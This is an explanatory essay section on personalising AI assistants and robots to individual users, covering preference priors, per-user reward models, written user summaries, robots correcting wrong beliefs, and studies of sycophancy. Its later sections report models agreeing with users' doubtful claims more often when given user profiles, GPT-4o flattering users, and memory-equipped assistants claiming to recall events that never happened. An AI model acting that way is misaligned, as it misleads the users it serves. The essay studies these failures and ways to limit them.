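### What other users reveal about a new one

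Suppose a chat assistant has records of past users, who preferred a short answer to a long one 80 per cent of the time. Its designers give these records the weight of 20 observations, as if each new user had already made 20 choices and picked the short answer 16 times. After n real choices, s of them for the short answer, the assistant estimates that this user prefers short answers with probability

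(16 + s) / (20 + n).

It gives short answers as long as the estimate is above one half.

A typical user, who prefers short answers 80 per cent of the time, gets them from the first question. But suppose a new user prefers them only 20 per cent of the time. After n choices we expect s to be 0.2n, so the expected estimate is (16 + 0.2n) / (20 + n). This falls to 60 per cent after 10 choices and drops below 50 per cent only after more than 20.

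An assistant that started with no assumption about length and followed the majority of the user's choices so far would give either user the wrong length only once or twice on average. The prior prevents those one or two mistakes for the typical user but causes about 20 more for the unusual user. It reduces the total number of mistakes only if fewer than about one user in 15 is unusual in this way.

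A weight of 20 implies that such people are much rarer than that, with only about one user in 450 preferring long answers more often than not. The right weight depends on how much users differ, so a million records don't justify a heavy prior if the people in them disagree.

Designers can do better by recording how people differ as well as what they prefer on average. Suppose the records show that nine users in ten choose short answers 80 per cent of the time, and the tenth chooses long answers 80 per cent of the time. Each time a new user picks a long answer, the odds that they are the type who prefers long answers rise fourfold (0.8/0.2), from 1:9 to 4:9 and then to 16:9. The assistant switches to long answers once the user's long choices outnumber their short ones by two. For a user who prefers long answers, this takes between three and four choices on average, instead of more than 20.

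### Learning the ways in which people differ

Real users differ in many more ways than this, and nobody has a complete list. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning the list from the comparisons that developers already collect for RLHF. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for every user. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, a system trained on those scores can either always give the first, which disappoints 49 per cent of people every time, or give each answer in proportion to its support, which disappoints everybody about half the time. A system that scored answers by each user's own preferences could give everyone the answer they prefer.

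In their model, the reward for person h is

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y),

where x is the request, y is the answer, φ is a list of reward features and w_h is the person's list of weights. The driver's reward in the merging study had the same form, but there the researchers chose the features by hand. Here, a network learns them from many raters' comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula and a label that shows which rater made each comparison. When a new user arrives, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, of which there may be just 32. The user doesn't have to explain their preferences, only to choose between pairs of answers.

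Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a model's performance on the training data can differ from its performance on the whole population. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons each of them makes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference in average loss is at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and B measures how much the average loss varies between people. Extra comparisons from the same raters reduce W/n but don't change B, so the limit stays above zero if the group of raters is fixed. Adding raters brings the limit toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

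For example, suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With 50 comparisons from each of 20 raters, the limit is 0.150. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons from the same 20 people lowers it only to 0.148. Collecting the same total of 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 people, one each, lowers it to 0.020. In practice, each rater has to make more than one comparison for the program to estimate their individual weights.

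The researchers tested the method on synthetic users so that they could control how much the users disagreed. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 kinds of user. A small language model learned 32 features from comparisons made by 60 raters. The program then used some of the choices of 500 new users to fit each user's weights on those features, and predicted their other choices.

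| Comparisons from the new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |
| Shared model with no personal weights | 62.6% |

The shared model was better for users who had made five comparisons or fewer, and the personal model was better for those who had made ten or more. A designer could presumably start with the shared model and switch to the personal one later. The personal model's advantage also depends on how much users disagree. The shared model improved when the researchers made users more alike, and if everyone agreed, personal weights would only give the program more to learn.

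The researchers also tried fitting personal weights to features from an ordinary reward model, trained on the raters' comparisons without information about who made them. This predicted 62.9 per cent of choices, hardly better than no adaptation. Adapting to a new user worked only when the earlier training had accounted for differences between people.

These synthetic users suited the method because their preferences were weighted sums of features. In a less artificial test, publicly available reward models stood in for users, and the researchers kept only the examples on which several of them disagreed. The adapted model matched or beat the shared one in most cases. But each of those reward models was trained on many people's pooled judgements, so this still did not test the method on individuals.

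### A written summary of each user

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described each user in words instead of numbers. Their method is called PLUS, for Preference Learning Using Summarization. A language model, the summariser, reads a few of a user's past conversations and writes up to 50 words about what the user prefers. The reward model then reads this summary along with a possible answer and scores the answer for that user. Training alternates between two steps:

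1. The summariser stays fixed while the reward model learns to predict users' choices from the summaries.
2. The reward model stays fixed while reinforcement learning improves the summariser. The reward for a summary z is log σ(r(winner | z) − r(loser | z)), which is higher when the summary helps the reward model predict the user's choice.

The second step teaches the summariser what to mention. In one test, half the users preferred to read about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summariser wrote that one user liked "short, factual information", which didn't help predict the user's next choice. After training, it wrote that the user wanted information about cats, not dogs.

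The table shows how often PLUS and a single shared reward model of the same size predicted users' choices.

| Users | Shared reward model | PLUS |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer either cats or dogs | 44.2% | 99.8% |
| Prefer birds or rabbits, after training on cats and dogs | 49.5% | 93.7% |
| Value either helpfulness or honesty | 58.1% | 69.4% |
| Value different combinations of four qualities | 53.5% | 62.1% |
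| Real people from the training data, in new conversations | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Real people who were not in the training data | 62.9% | 59.7% |

When users' preferences are exact opposites, a shared model can do no better than chance. PLUS also did well with people who preferred birds or rabbits, so it had learned to infer which animal someone likes instead of just sorting people into two known types.

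The results are much weaker for real people. On PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries, PLUS was 3 points better than the shared model for people in its training data and 3 points worse for new people. Nam and colleagues suggest that the shared model did well by predicting the majority's choice, and that the training data, from 1,000 people, was too small to capture how much people varied. PLUS also had only three past examples from each person. With three comparisons, the shared model also won in the study of reward features. Even a reward model given people's own statements of what they valued predicted only 62.3 per cent of new people's choices.

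The summaries were more useful to a larger language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 65.9 per cent of strangers' choices without a summary and 72.1 per cent with one. But the newer GPT-4.1 predicted 74.4 per cent either way, so some of what the summary added for GPT-4o may have been general knowledge about which answers people like. Nam and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's personalised answers beat its ordinary ones 72 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because the judge was a reward model that relied on people's stated values, and that kind of model had predicted strangers' choices poorly.

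One clear advantage of written summaries over a list of weights is that users can read them. If a summary wrongly says that a user likes long explanations, the user could correct it.

### Mistakes made while learning

A system that misjudges answer length wastes a little of the user's time, but a robot that is wrong about where someone is going could injure them before it has time to correct its prediction. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) worked out how long such a correction can take.

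They treated the robot's belief about a person as something the person's actions steer. Each action changes both the person's position and the robot's belief, so a program can search for the quickest or slowest sequence of actions that leads the robot to a confident and correct belief. In the best case, the person makes their goal as obvious as possible, and in the worst case, they act as confusingly as they can while still behaving plausibly for someone with that goal.

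In one of their simulations, a robot car turns left at a junction as another car approaches. The other driver may go straight on or turn. The robot car starts with a plan that is safe in both cases, then commits to a plan for the goal it estimates is more likely. When it committed after a third of a second, the smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 metres if it had started undecided and −1.55 metres if it had started with the wrong belief. A negative gap means the cars overlapped. When it waited for the worst-case learning time, the average was between 0.54 and 0.58 metres, whatever its initial belief.

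The robot car still got closer to its destination when its initial belief was right, finishing 2.3 metres away on average, compared with 5.3 metres when the belief was wrong. A car that never committed finished 6.9 metres away. Because the first car waited for the worst case, a wrong initial belief delayed it instead of causing a crash.

Some wrong beliefs are also easier to correct than others. In another simulation, a robot watched someone walk through a bookstore and estimated how much they cared about avoiding obstacles, on a scale from 0 to 1. If its first estimate was 0.9 and the true value was 0.1, it needed about 4.7 seconds to correct the estimate, even in the best case. From a first estimate of 0.25, it could reach any other value in under 2.2 seconds. Even people in a hurry have to walk round the shelves, so they behave much like people who dislike obstacles. Designers might therefore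 choose a starting estimate that people can correct quickly, even if another value is more common. The method is practical only for simple models so far, since these examples had just one unknown number or two possible goals.

Caution can also limit what a robot learns. In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya and Liu (2022) simulated a robot that was learning how a person moves and reacts to it. One version sought out situations it couldn't predict, another avoided them, and a third headed for its own destination. The exploring version stayed close to the person and learned the best model of their reactions. But a safety controller, which kept the robot from coming too near, intervened about 20 times in 100 steps, compared with about 6 times for the version that headed for its destination. These interventions made the exploring robot's model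 less accurate.

The version that avoided uncertainty moved away from the person. Its predictions were accurate at the time because it was too far away to affect the person's behavior, but its model failed in new encounters. The robot car in the merging study had a similar problem. In Pandya and Liu's simulation, caution did little harm when the person reacted to the robot from further away, because the robot could learn from a safe distance.

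A system may make fewer mistakes without being more cautious if it generalises from each mistake as people would. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a robot that is penalised for stealing candy. The robot should learn from this not to do other things that people consider similarly harmful, without having to try them.

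They tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and both people and language models judged how similar the actions were to each other. Each learning program received one model's similarity judgements and then made 1,000 choices, each from ten actions. After each choice, it received a score based on people's ratings. Programs whose similarity judgements were closer to people's chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50, and they scored higher on actions they had never tried.

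In simulations, performance got worse as the researchers corrupted the similarity judgements more. This suggests that the human-like judgements caused the improvement. Using very inaccurate judgements was worse than using none.

The researchers found the same pattern for a range of other human judgements, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where human-like similarity judgements gave no significant advantage on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on the individual. For these further judgements, the program learned average ratings from 20 people. The study is therefore good evidence that a shared human model makes it safer to learn what people have in common, but not that it makes it safer to learn one person's unusual values.

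### Agreement with the user

A system could learn one person's preferences accurately and still serve them badly, since many people enjoy being told they are right. Training on user ratings has already taught models to flatter users. Giving a model personal information about a user can have a similar effect without further training.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this effect in 14 language models. They generated 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to invite agreement with a doubtful claim, and counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the failure rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini.

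Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were not just reacting to the presence of personal details. A long conversation between the profile and the message reduced the increase to between 2.4 and 3.5 points. Without any profile, past conversations raised the rate by about 2 points, even when they came from a different invented person. These figures measure how sensitive the models are, but not how often real users receive this kind of agreement.

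*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with user profiles and memories of earlier conversations. Personal information worsened average scores by 61.7 per cent for agreeing too readily, 45.9 per cent for bringing up irrelevant personal details and 41.7 per cent for narrowing the options the models suggested. These are changes in the study's own scores, so we can't compare them directly with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' percentage points.

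The most direct way to test whether personalisation entrenches bias is to check whether it narrows the options a model offers. Wang and colleagues gave models 100 requests for advice on behalf of 50 invented people, then pooled the suggestions and marked which would be useful to each person. They could then check which useful suggestions a model left out and whether the omissions depended on characteristics such as age, gender or economic status. For example, a kitchen assistant that narrows options in this way might learn that a cook is 80 and stop suggesting ambitious recipes that the cook would have loved.

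A model can seem helpful when it brings up irrelevant details about the user. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, a user who valued autonomy asked about the appeal of cats, and the model linked cats' independence to the user's own love of independence. Nam and colleagues present this as successful personalisation, but other users might find it ingratiating.

Memory also creates a new way for an assistant to wrongly agree with a user. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes questions referring to plausible events that never happened. A sycophantic assistant may say it remembers these events even though it has no evidence of them.

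### One model for everyone or one for each person

A single shared model avoids some of these problems, but it can override less common preferences. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that supposedly universal definitions of human values often reflect the opinions of the few people who rate answers or write the rating guidelines. One of their examples is a statement blaming immigrants for all of a country's problems, which some people would call hate speech and others a political opinion. A shared model has to favour one of these views, and people who hold the other can't change the model by using the system.

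Arzberger and colleagues want systems to adapt to the situation they are used in, but they don't think every individual needs separate treatment, because groups of people share many values. Matching people to groups may also be more practical, because a system needs fewer answers to work out which known group someone resembles than to learn all their preferences from scratch, as the example with two kinds of user showed. But the system may be wrong about people who resemble no group in its data.

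A shared model doesn't reliably prevent flattery either. GPT-4o flattered users after its April 2025 update, which used shared reward signals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences that developers can use to train shared models. In all three, people tended to choose the more agreeable answer, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

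When a user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. How much a shared model learns to flatter therefore depends heavily on who judged the answers and what the developers asked them to judge.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate matters of taste from matters of fact. How spicy a recipe should be depends on who will eat it, but whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an assistant may need to leave out the user's profile when a request calls for factual correction. Barreto and colleagues point out that designers could add features for agreed standards, such as safety and factual accuracy, to their model. One way to do this would be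 to score answers with

r_h(x, y) = s(x, y) + w_h · φ(x, y),

where s is a shared score for accuracy and safety that an individual's choices can't change. The designers would also have to limit the personal part. Otherwise, a strong enough liking for reassurance could outweigh the penalty for telling someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe.

This arrangement still requires someone to decide what belongs in the shared score. The decision is easy for mushrooms, but people disagree about whether the statement about immigrants is a matter of opinion. The designers would have to settle that question for everyone before the system could adapt to individual users.
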